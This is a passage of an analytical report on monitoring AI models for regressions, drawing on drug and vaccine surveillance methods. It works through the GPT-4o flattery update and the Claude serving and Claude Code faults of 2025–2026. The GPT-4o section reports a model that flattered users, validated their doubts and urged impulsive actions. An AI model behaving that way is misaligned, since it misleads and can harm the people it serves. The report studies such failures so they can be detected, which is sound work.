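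Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by doing enough testing before release and publishing a summary. Such an exemption would be a mistake for behavioral regressions, because reports are most useful for problems the tests missed.

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and certain breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes draft instructions from September 2025 for reporting these incidents to national authorities. According to AI CERTs, a training company, the draft includes a standard form covering the system's identity, the timeline, the severity and the response. This would make reports easier to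 compare, particularly if the form had a field for the exact version of the model and harness.

Few such reports are likely soon. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

ChatGPT and similar products come under other parts of the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An amending law published on July 24, 2026 (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*) puts the Office in sole charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Sending reports to one office should make them more consistent, but a modest increase in flattery or false statements would rarely count as a serious incident.

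California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These mostly involve catastrophic risks, or deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the definition was too narrow to cover the hack by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that also cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

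California may ask for more incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they are not yet law.

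These duties are unlikely to produce enough comparable reports to detect an ordinary regression. Even the broader collections of news stories are small. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a count of 362 AI incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and argues that the real numbers are much higher, partly because the law sets a high bar for mandatory reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 20 entries for OpenAI in the AI Incident Database. If 1% of reports were about flattery, the expected number among those 20 would be 0.2, which is too few to compare versions of ChatGPT.

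A single report of a serious incident is still valuable. If a user dies after following a chatbot's advice, investigators don't need a ratio to justify looking into it. To find common but milder harms, regulators would need the developers' own complaint data. A law could require each large developer to submit monthly counts of user reports for each version and type of harm, along with the number of conversations. The regulator could keep these figures confidential, since they would reveal a lot about the company's business.

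Such figures would be more useful for comparing two versions of one company's model than for comparing companies. Even if its model were better, a company with a prominent report button would receive more complaints than a competitor that hid the button in a menu. Publishing a ranking would therefore reward companies for making it hard to complain, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard for how easily users can report.

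## How well report screening has worked for drugs, vaccines and devices

Drug regulators have used statistics to screen reports of suspected side effects for more than two decades, and researchers have checked the method against harms that were later confirmed. In one large European test, it flagged about half of the important new harms before ordinary review did. It is poor at detecting harms that are common even among people not taking the drug, such as heart attacks, and it has revealed little about medical devices that contain AI.

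### Tests on known harms

To test a screening method, researchers need a reference set, a list of drug-harm pairs that experts consider real and preferably also pairs they consider false. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) built its list from regulators' decisions. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covers 191 products and the side effects added to their official descriptions between September 2003 and March 2007. Of these side effects, 405 were medically important. Researchers then checked EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected side effects, to see when a simple rule would have flagged each one. The rule required at least three reports and a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) whose 95% interval lay entirely above 1.

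The rule flagged 217 of the 405 harms (54%) before regulators did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It flagged 79 later than regulators and missed 109 during the study period. An early flag wouldn't always have led to early action, since three reports may be too few to justify a warning.

The rule also produced 1,561 flags that needed further evaluation, or about seven for every harm caught early. Each evaluation can take a lot of work. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes how, in Italy for example, regional centers and the national medicines agency read every relevant report in the Italian and European databases and search the medical literature. EMA concluded that statistical screening should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

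To measure false alarms properly, researchers also need pairs known to be false. Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, used 165 true and 234 false pairs involving heart attacks, gastrointestinal bleeding, and liver and kidney injury. They screened VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of more than 21 million reports, with both the reporting odds ratio (ROR) and the information component (IC), and varied which reports they included. The table shows five of their seven set-ups.

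| Reports used | True harms missed, ROR | True harms missed, IC | False pairs flagged, ROR | False pairs flagged, IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | 36% | 36% | 7% | 7% |
| Only those from health professionals | 43% | 44% | 6% | 6% |
| Only those from the drug's first five years | 60% | 64% | 3% | 3% |
| Compared only with drugs for similar conditions | 52% | 53% | 17% | 15% |
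| Also counting other drugs the patient was taking | 24% | 25% | 38% | 35% |

The choice of reports affected the results far more than the choice of statistic, which hardly mattered. For about 60% of the pairs, an analyst could get either a flag or no flag by changing the set-up. Khouri and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the analysis plan in advance and running several set-ups. True harms typically triggered a flag in five of the seven set-ups and false pairs in none, so the number of flags was good evidence of whether a harm was real. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes another comparison, across several national, international and company databases, in which no algorithm was consistently best and results depended heavily on the threshold and the database.

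Even with a 7% false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong, because real screening covers many more false pairs than true ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drug-harm pairs are real. At the rates in the table's first row, screening would flag 64 of the real pairs and about 720 of the others, so only one flag in 12 would be correct.

These tests also benefit from hindsight. Doctors report a harm more readily once they have read about it, which makes well-known harms easier to find than new ones. To reduce this effect, *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) used 62 harms that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, along with 75 false drug-harm pairs, and screened the FDA's database as it stood in earlier years. The AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.81 with all the data, 0.77 with data up to the end of 2011 and 0.70 with data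 up to the end of 2007. Even the 2011 figure may reflect some hindsight, because the FDA can start investigating a harm up to two years before it changes the label.

Some screening programs also consider report quality. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a score that gives credit for complete and recent reports, reports from several countries, and written accounts of what happened. In earlier tests on past data, the score seemed to work better than disproportionality alone.

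### A harm that reports caught

In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. By early July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel blockage that can require surgery. That month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors temporarily stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

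The number of reports alone was not alarming. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and even without the vaccine, intussusception hospitalized about 51 of every 100,000 infants each year. Chance alone would therefore produce about 15 cases in the week after a dose (1.5 million × 51/100,000 ÷ 52), and only 12 of the reports described a case that began within that week.

But 13 of the 15 cases followed the first of the vaccine's three doses, and doctors had probably reported only some of the cases they saw. Officials also had reason to look for this harm. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 others, though chance could easily explain the difference. A later study comparing affected infants with healthy ones confirmed the suspicion, with the odds of intussusception about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the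 first dose.

The reporting system worked because the harm was rare and dramatic and appeared within days of the injection. The people reading the reports were also looking for a particular harm, which is easier than screening for thousands of possible ones. The reports justified only a pause and an investigation, and measuring the risk required a study with a comparison group.

### A harm that reports handled badly

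The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In June 2000, it received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The difference was at first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. A warning was added to the label in 2002, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking a placebo.

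In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) retrospectively searched VigiBase for reports of heart attacks with rofecoxib as the suspected cause. They found none before the last quarter of 2003. The statistical signal appeared a year later, just after the drug was withdrawn. Their search terms did not include plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed some earlier reports.

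Medical records gave a much earlier warning. Patadia and colleagues examined databases covering about 30 million people in four European countries, which recorded 49 heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib in the second half of 2000. By the third quarter of that year, the rate of heart attacks was about 4.5 times as high during use of the drug as at other times. Doctors recorded these heart attacks as part of normal care, whether or not they suspected the drug. They probably failed to report many of them as possible side effects because people who take painkillers for arthritis are often old enough to have heart attacks anyway.

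The estimate from medical records has weaknesses. It did not correct for differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't, and the ratio fell to between 2 and 3 in 2002. Getting access to the records could also have delayed the finding by six months to a year. Even an earlier signal might not have led to an earlier withdrawal, since a trial had already shown the danger and experts had explained it away.

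Publicity then led to a surge of late reports. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks linked to rofecoxib, and 93% of them described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the warnings. The lower bound of the reporting ratio's interval rose from 2.9 in late 2004 to 48 in 2006, when the drug was no longer on sale. Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors may have felt more confident reporting once regulators had confirmed the risk, and that lawsuits may have encouraged patients to report.

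Rofecoxib may be an extreme case. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, recent studies suggest that publicity distorts screening less than researchers once thought. Analysts can plot the ratio over time to see whether it jumped after a news story or a warning.

### Masking, confounding and duplicates

Reports about one drug can hide a signal about another, an effect called masking. The thousands of late reports about rofecoxib made heart attacks a larger share of all reports, so any other drug that caused heart attacks would have stood out less. Masking is strongest when the comparison group consists of similar drugs. A cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs because several of them also damage the heart.

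The results of Khouri and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be. When they compared each drug only with others used for similar conditions, the ROR missed 86 of the 165 true harms instead of 59. Masking probably explains part of this increase. The narrower comparison also flagged more false pairs, 39 instead of 17, which masking doesn't explain.

Analysts use such narrow comparisons to reduce confounding, where a drug appears harmful because of who takes it. For example, a diabetes drug can seem to cause pancreatitis because people with diabetes already have a higher risk of it. Confounding also arises when patients take several drugs at once. ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, can appear to cause low blood sugar because many people take them with diabetes drugs. When Khouri and colleagues counted every drug a patient was taking, the ROR flagged 88 of the 234 false pairs,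 compared with 17 when they counted only the suspected drug.

Duplicates can also be numerous. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, gathered manufacturers' safety notices about AI devices from the regulators of 18 European countries. They found 686 relevant notices, but only 179 after removing duplicates. Counting every copy would have inflated the total almost fourfold. Safety notices differ from harm reports, but analysts who count harm reports face the same problem, and even careful cleaning usually leaves some duplicates.

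### When the number of people exposed is known

In active surveillance, researchers follow a known group of people through medical records and count every case of harm instead of waiting for reports, so they can calculate a rate. They usually want to check the data often, which raises the problem of repeated testing. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) identifies 15 methods for finding signals in healthcare databases, including sequential tests designed for repeated checks.

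US vaccine researchers have used a version called the maximized sequential probability ratio test. Suppose c is the number of cases seen so far among vaccinated people, and μ is the number expected if the vaccine does no harm. When c is larger than μ, the test calculates:

LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the data fit an increased risk than an unchanged one. When c is no larger than μ, the LLR is zero. The researchers raise an alarm the first time the LLR passes a threshold, which they choose so that a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm during the planned surveillance. If they plan to stop when the expected number of cases reaches 10, the threshold is about 3.5.

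Suppose they expect 4 cases by a certain week. If they have seen 10, the LLR is 3.2 and they keep watching, but at 11 it is 4.1 and they raise the alarm. A researcher who looked at the data only once could use an ordinary 5% test and would need just 9 cases. They need two more because they can check at any time.

In the older sequential test, researchers choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for, such as a doubling. The ratio in that test is an e-value, so the threshold of 20 for a gambler's winnings can also be used for it. The maximized version uses whichever increase best fits the data. This helps when nobody knows how large the harm might be, but it also makes chance patterns look more convincing, so the ratio has to reach about 32, whose logarithm is the LLR threshold of 3.5.

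The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links records from several large US healthcare organizations, used this test to monitor the MMRV vaccine. MMRV, licensed in September 2005, combined the existing measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with the chickenpox vaccine. In February 2008, the project's researchers gave the government's vaccine advisers preliminary evidence of a doubled risk of seizures caused by fever. The advisers stopped recommending the combined vaccine over separate injections.

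The researchers later compared 83,107 children who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received the two vaccines separately on the same day. The risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high with MMRV (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). That is about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, or about 36 among the children who received MMRV. Reports alone could easily have missed this increase, because fever seizures are fairly common at that age and parents might not connect one with an injection given a week earlier.

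The comparison resembles a staged rollout of a model update. One group received the old form of the vaccines and the other received a new form covering the same diseases, and the researchers knew the size of each group. Pre-licensing trials had also shown more fevers with MMRV, so seizures were an obvious harm to monitor.

Health records do not always reveal harms better than reports do. *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data* found that, with data from all years, screening reports to the FDA identified 77% of known harms, compared with 45% to 73% for European health records, depending on the harm. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a review of methods for health records, lists average accuracy scores that mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8 on the scale that Harpaz and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A poor method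 can score that low even with millions of records.

Searching records for any possible harm has also produced few discoveries. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, only 2.9% of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019 were based on such population data, and most of those studies assessed suspicions raised elsewhere. In a pilot study using British records, reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals and dismissed more than 400. Active surveillance is most convincing when researchers already have a short list of harms to watch.

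### What happened with medical AI

The FDA collects reports about devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%).

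Babic and colleagues reported an even higher concentration, with more than 98% of reports coming from fewer than five devices. Their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for 82% of reports, doesn't support that figure. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found reports for only 36 of 691 devices.

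A device with few reports may still be unsafe. Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled by August 2024, and 22 of those had neither a matching report in MAUDE nor a European safety notice. Some of these recalls may have fixed a fault before it hurt anyone, and the search may have missed reports that named a device differently. A device may also have many reports only because its manufacturer is conscientious or the device is popular. MAUDE doesn't record how often hospitals and patients use each device, so analysts can't calculate the rate of reports per use.

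The reports often lack basic facts. Of those that Babic and colleagues studied, 32% lacked the date of the event, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. None included the location, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and in both the reporter had said that the death was unrelated to the device or that nothing suggested a connection.

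Even a complete report may not show whether the AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another third gave too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a separate study of 266 reports, in which most problems arose when the device acquired its data. Problems with how people used the devices were more likely to harm patients.

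The main problem is that many AI errors are visible only across a group of patients, and better forms would not solve it. Suppose a program gives an 80% chance of disease to a patient who turns out to be healthy. The program may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single case proves it. MAUDE classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths, and has no category for a program whose probabilities are too high or that has become less accurate because its patients have changed. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may also ignore it without reporting anything.

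Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether the device treats similar patients alike and how well it works for different groups. This would be much closer to monitoring than to collecting complaints, and it would depend on manufacturers looking for faults in their own devices.

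### Which conditions hold for AI models

Report screening has worked best when people notice a harm soon after it happens and suspect the product. Some chatbot failures meet this condition, such as answering an English request for a recipe half in Thai. Reports are less likely to reveal an increase in false statements or mild flattery, because users often don't notice them and they also occur with the old version, just as heart attacks also occur in people who don't take painkillers. Harms that build up over months of use are even harder to connect to a particular update.

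Analysts also need to know which product each person used. This is easier for chatbots than for medical products because the developer can record it for every report. The developer can also count conversations and assign versions at random. Outside researchers lack these advantages unless the developer shares its data.

Detecting problems in time is a harder condition to meet. Drugs stay on the market unchanged for years, so a warning that arrives after two years can still protect many patients. Chatbot developers often replace a version within months, so a signal that took two years would be about a version that no longer existed. A large number of users can make up for this by producing reports faster. At the illustrative rates used earlier for a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, a version that tripled complaints about flattery would receive about 200 reports on its first day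 of full release, 6 of them about flattery, which would be enough to pass the usual PRR threshold. A product with a hundredth as many users would need more than three months to reach that threshold.

Someone also has to investigate the flags, most of which will be false alarms. Replaying conversations should make this easier for a chatbot than for a drug, but the developer still needs staff with the time to investigate and the authority to act on what they find. In the rofecoxib case, experts had strong evidence four years before the withdrawal but misread it.

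AI developers don't yet have a public reference set like the ones used to test drug screening, so nobody can say how many regressions a given threshold would catch. A developer could build a set from its own records of past updates that it later found to be harmful, then run the screening on the reports that arrived at the time. To measure false alarms, it could randomly split the users of a single version into two groups and screen one against the other. Any flag would be a false alarm, because both groups would have used the same model.

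## Three documented regressions run through the procedure

Outsiders can't run that test, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the complaints it received. But both companies have published detailed accounts of updates that went wrong. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025. Faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude worse in August and September 2025, and changes to the harness made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. The dates and causes in these accounts are enough to estimate which steps of the procedure would have helped. The estimates below are inferences, because they depend on report counts, test sizes and failure rates that the companies haven't disclosed.

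### GPT-4o, April 2025

The update combined a training signal based on users' ratings with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's pre-release behavior tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the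 system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a five-day regression reached many people.

The sample change plan would have sent this update to review, because the plan excludes new training signals. Reviewers would probably have named flattery as a likely side effect. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet built that work into its release tests. Testing each change separately would not have been enough, since each had looked beneficial by itself.

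The sample plan's acceptance test might still have missed the problem, because a model can correct a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and still tell an angry user to quit their job tonight. The test would also need prompts about plans, feelings and quarrels, and graders who judge whether each reply is too agreeable. The update would probably have failed such a test by a wide margin, since its flattery was obvious within days.

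OpenAI's A/B test was the right design for live monitoring, but it used the wrong measures, since flattery can raise ratings, usage and a version's score in side-by-side comparisons. Suppose graders had instead read conversations from both versions, and the update had raised the share with excessive flattery from 2% to 4%. With about 1,500 conversations per version, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting the change before the full release.

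User complaints revealed the problem about three days after the rollout began. Formal report screening could hardly have found it much sooner, because few people had the new version before April 24. The screening would also have needed a category for flattery to detect it.

### Claude, August to September 2025

On August 5, 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. It began deploying a fix on September 4.

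A separate fault began on August 25, when a configuration error made some servers produce misplaced text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. According to a company notice quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the software developer Simon Willison, the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and ended on August 28. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until September 2.

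In the same week, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each token. Since December 2024, that code had contained a workaround for a rounding problem that sometimes made the most likely token disappear. The rewrite fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut then sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and batch sizes. Turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behavior, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

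Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison notes that complaints about declining models often prove unfounded, which may help explain why companies are slow to act on them.

No practical release test would have caught the misrouting in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If Claude normally completes 80% of test tasks and each task is one request, a test needs about 52,000 tasks per version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall of 0.8 points, by the usual formula. The fall would have been smaller than that. Even if every misrouted request failed, the success rate would drop by only 0.64 points, because a fifth of those requests would have failed anyway.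 If misrouted requests still succeeded 60% of the time, the drop would be 0.16 points, and the test would need about 1.3 million tasks per version. With the same 60% success rate, about 3,300 would be enough at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted. But a test that bypassed the ordinary routing would have missed the fault however many tasks it included. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

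Live monitoring would have had the same difficulty. Under the same assumptions, reviewers who graded 1,000 random requests a day would have seen 8 misrouted requests and between one and two extra failures, on top of about 200 ordinary ones. A full day with 16% of requests misrouted would have added about 32 failures, enough for a control chart to raise an alarm within a day or two. The chart would probably have detected the change of August 29 but not the misrouting in the 24 days before it.

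The corrupted text was much easier to detect because software can search every reply for unexpected characters. If Thai or Chinese characters normally appeared in one English reply in 100,000 and the fault raised that to one in 1,000, an automatic count would show the change within minutes on a busy service. Anthropic later added such a check to its release process. Engineers could have tested the faulty shortcut by comparing its choices with those of an exact calculation, but a test that tried only a few batch sizes could still have missed the bug.

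User reports would have been more useful if each had recorded which group of servers produced the answer, a field missing from the form suggested earlier. Suppose Anthropic normally received 1,000 reports a week, 8 of them about the 0.8% of requests that the fault later affected. If misrouting made complaints five times as likely, those 8 would become 40, and the total would rise only from 1,000 to 1,032, which is within normal variation. Because the fault made many kinds of answers worse for a few people, disproportionality analysis without the server field would probably have found only an increase in reports of strange characters.

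Complaints did help to find the last affected model, Opus 3. On September 12, Anthropic linked them to the shortcut bug and rolled the change back for that model. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company added Opus 3 to the public incident notice ten minutes before announcing that it had dealt with all the causes it had identified.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic made three changes to the harness of Claude Code, its coding product, within six weeks. On March 4, it lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model had sometimes thought for so long that the product appeared frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting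 more visible, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 it reversed the change.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the product clear it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and staff who used the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

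On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a system prompt that told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on April 20.

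Anthropic's tests had already detected that lowering effort to medium reduced quality, and the company judged the loss acceptable. A change plan would have made Anthropic decide beforehand how much quality to give up for speed, but the company might have chosen a margin that allowed the change. Giving medium effort to a random tenth of users first would have shown whether they complained more than the rest. Since complaints about lower intelligence can cover almost any task, Anthropic would have needed to compare the number of reports per session rather than each type of complaint's share of all reports.

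The sample plan excludes changes to memory, so the change to stored reasoning would probably have gone to review. An acceptance test would have caught the bug only if it included sessions left idle for an hour. Anthropic called this a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. A random sample of real sessions would have included many like these. Each time the product dropped reasoning, it also could not reuse stored work from the previous turn, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Counting these reuse failures during a staged rollout could have revealed the bug before any grader read a conversation.

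The sample plan would not have allowed the length limit, a system prompt change, in the same release as a new model. Releasing them together made the loss hard to see in live use, because any gain from the new model could have hidden it. A large enough acceptance test could have found it. For a 90% chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points from a success rate of 80%, a test would need about 3,700 tasks per version. With 500, the chance would be only about 22%. Anthropic hasn't said how many tasks its first tests used, so their clean results may mean very little. Such results from a small test would not have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points.

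### The dispute over one user's logs

One developer tried to measure the decline from outside. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1. Claude itself wrote the analysis, which found that the model read 6.6 files per edit up to February 12 but only 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The developer's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls, then to 11.4 in late March.

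The analysis attributed the regression to a reduction in thinking. Anthropic had started to hide the text of the model's reasoning in early March, and by March 12 none was visible in the logs. The analysis estimated the reasoning's length from a signature attached to each block, which had closely tracked the length while both were visible. By this estimate, reasoning had already shrunk by two-thirds in late February.

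Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the text only affected the display. He suggested that the causes were instead the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think and was introduced on February 9. The developer answered that the decline had continued with adaptive thinking off and effort at its maximum, and accused Anthropic of reducing thinking when its servers were busy. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

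The logs are good evidence that this developer's sessions changed, but weak evidence about the cause. Most of the fall in reading came in mid-February, before any of the changes Anthropic later named. Adaptive thinking fits those dates better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms align closely with the three causes in Anthropic's account, but the logs end two weeks before one of those causes, the length limit, appeared.

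Reads per edit was also an unstable measure. It fell from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 6.3 in the second, about as large a relative fall as the later one, although the analysis counts both weeks as good. In early March, the developer also went from running a few sessions at a time to ten or more, across more projects, so the work had changed too.

A script detected the model trying to stop early 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the developer wrote the script in response to the decline, so the lack of earlier detections shows little unless someone runs the same search on the older logs. The evidence that thinking varied with server load is also weak. After March 8, estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them.

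Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many tokens its models spent on reasoning each week at each setting. The developer asked for that number to appear with every response, which would let customers check it themselves. The rate of user interruptions is also a promising measure for live monitoring, because software can count them in every session and a staged rollout would show whether the new version causes more of them.

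### Which steps would probably have caught each change

In the table, "review" means the sample plan, or a similar plan for the harness, would have required someone to examine the change before release, though the reviewer could still have approved it. All entries after the second column are inferences.

| Change | Time live | Change plan | Acceptance test | Live monitoring | Report screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
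| GPT-4o: ratings signal and other changes | 5 days | Review | Only with prompts about plans and feelings | Probably, if graders looked for flattery | Yes, after full release |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 30 days | No | No | Only after August 29 | Only if reports recorded the server |
| Claude: corrupted text | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | No | Possibly | Probably, within hours | Probably |
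| Claude: faulty token shortcut | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | No | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 34 days | Review | Detected but accepted | Probably | Probably, from reports per session |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 days | Review | Only with idle sessions | Probably | Probably |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | Review | Yes, with enough tasks | Unlikely | Unlikely |

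The change plan does badly on the 2025 faults because nobody intended to change Claude's answers. A plan covering the serving software could require proof that answers stay the same, but Anthropic already had strict standards for this, and its tests weren't sensitive enough to detect violations.

Hindsight makes the procedure look better than it is. Anyone who knows the cause can easily name a test that would have found it, such as leaving a session idle for an hour, but a developer writing the plan in advance would have had to choose that test from thousands of others. The companies' accounts also don't show how many harmless updates the same rules would have delayed.

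More recent incidents are harder to judge. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI said it was investigating a possible problem affecting three of its API services. The initial notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), gives no cause and doesn't describe what users experienced.

### Finding the cause of a signal

When reports or monitoring suggest a regression, the developer needs to find out whether an update caused it and, if so, which part. The three incidents show different ways of doing this.

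Removing one change at a time works well for a system prompt because testers can delete a line and rerun the same tasks within hours. Anthropic found the harmful length limit this way. But testing many lines, like monitoring frequently, raises the chance of a false alarm, so the developer should repeat any apparent finding on fresh tasks. Anthropic's result is more convincing because the drop appeared in two models.

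A change can also be harmful only when combined with others. Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Adding that line alone to the old prompt might not have revealed the problem, so removing it from the complete new prompt was the better test.

Removing a change made in training is much more expensive. To test three training changes by leaving out one at a time, OpenAI would have had to train three more models, and testing every combination would have taken eight models in all. This may be why OpenAI gave only an early assessment of what caused GPT-4o's flattery.

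Outsiders often change several things at once. InfoQ reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in Claude Code after Anthropic removed the length limit. The user wrote a workaround that countered five suspected problems. InfoQ treats the workaround's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but any of the five fixes could have caused the improvement.

Comparing affected with unaffected traffic is most useful when a fault affects only some requests. In the misrouting example, detecting a 0.16-point fall in the overall success rate would take 1.3 million tasks per version. But if engineers knew which servers had handled each request, they could compare the 60% success rate on the wrong servers with the 80% rate on the right ones, using only about 100 tasks from each group. Differences between platforms could also have made a fault in the model's weights an unlikely explanation,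 since misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. In 2026, Anthropic similarly ruled out the API early on, which suggested that the fault was in the harness.

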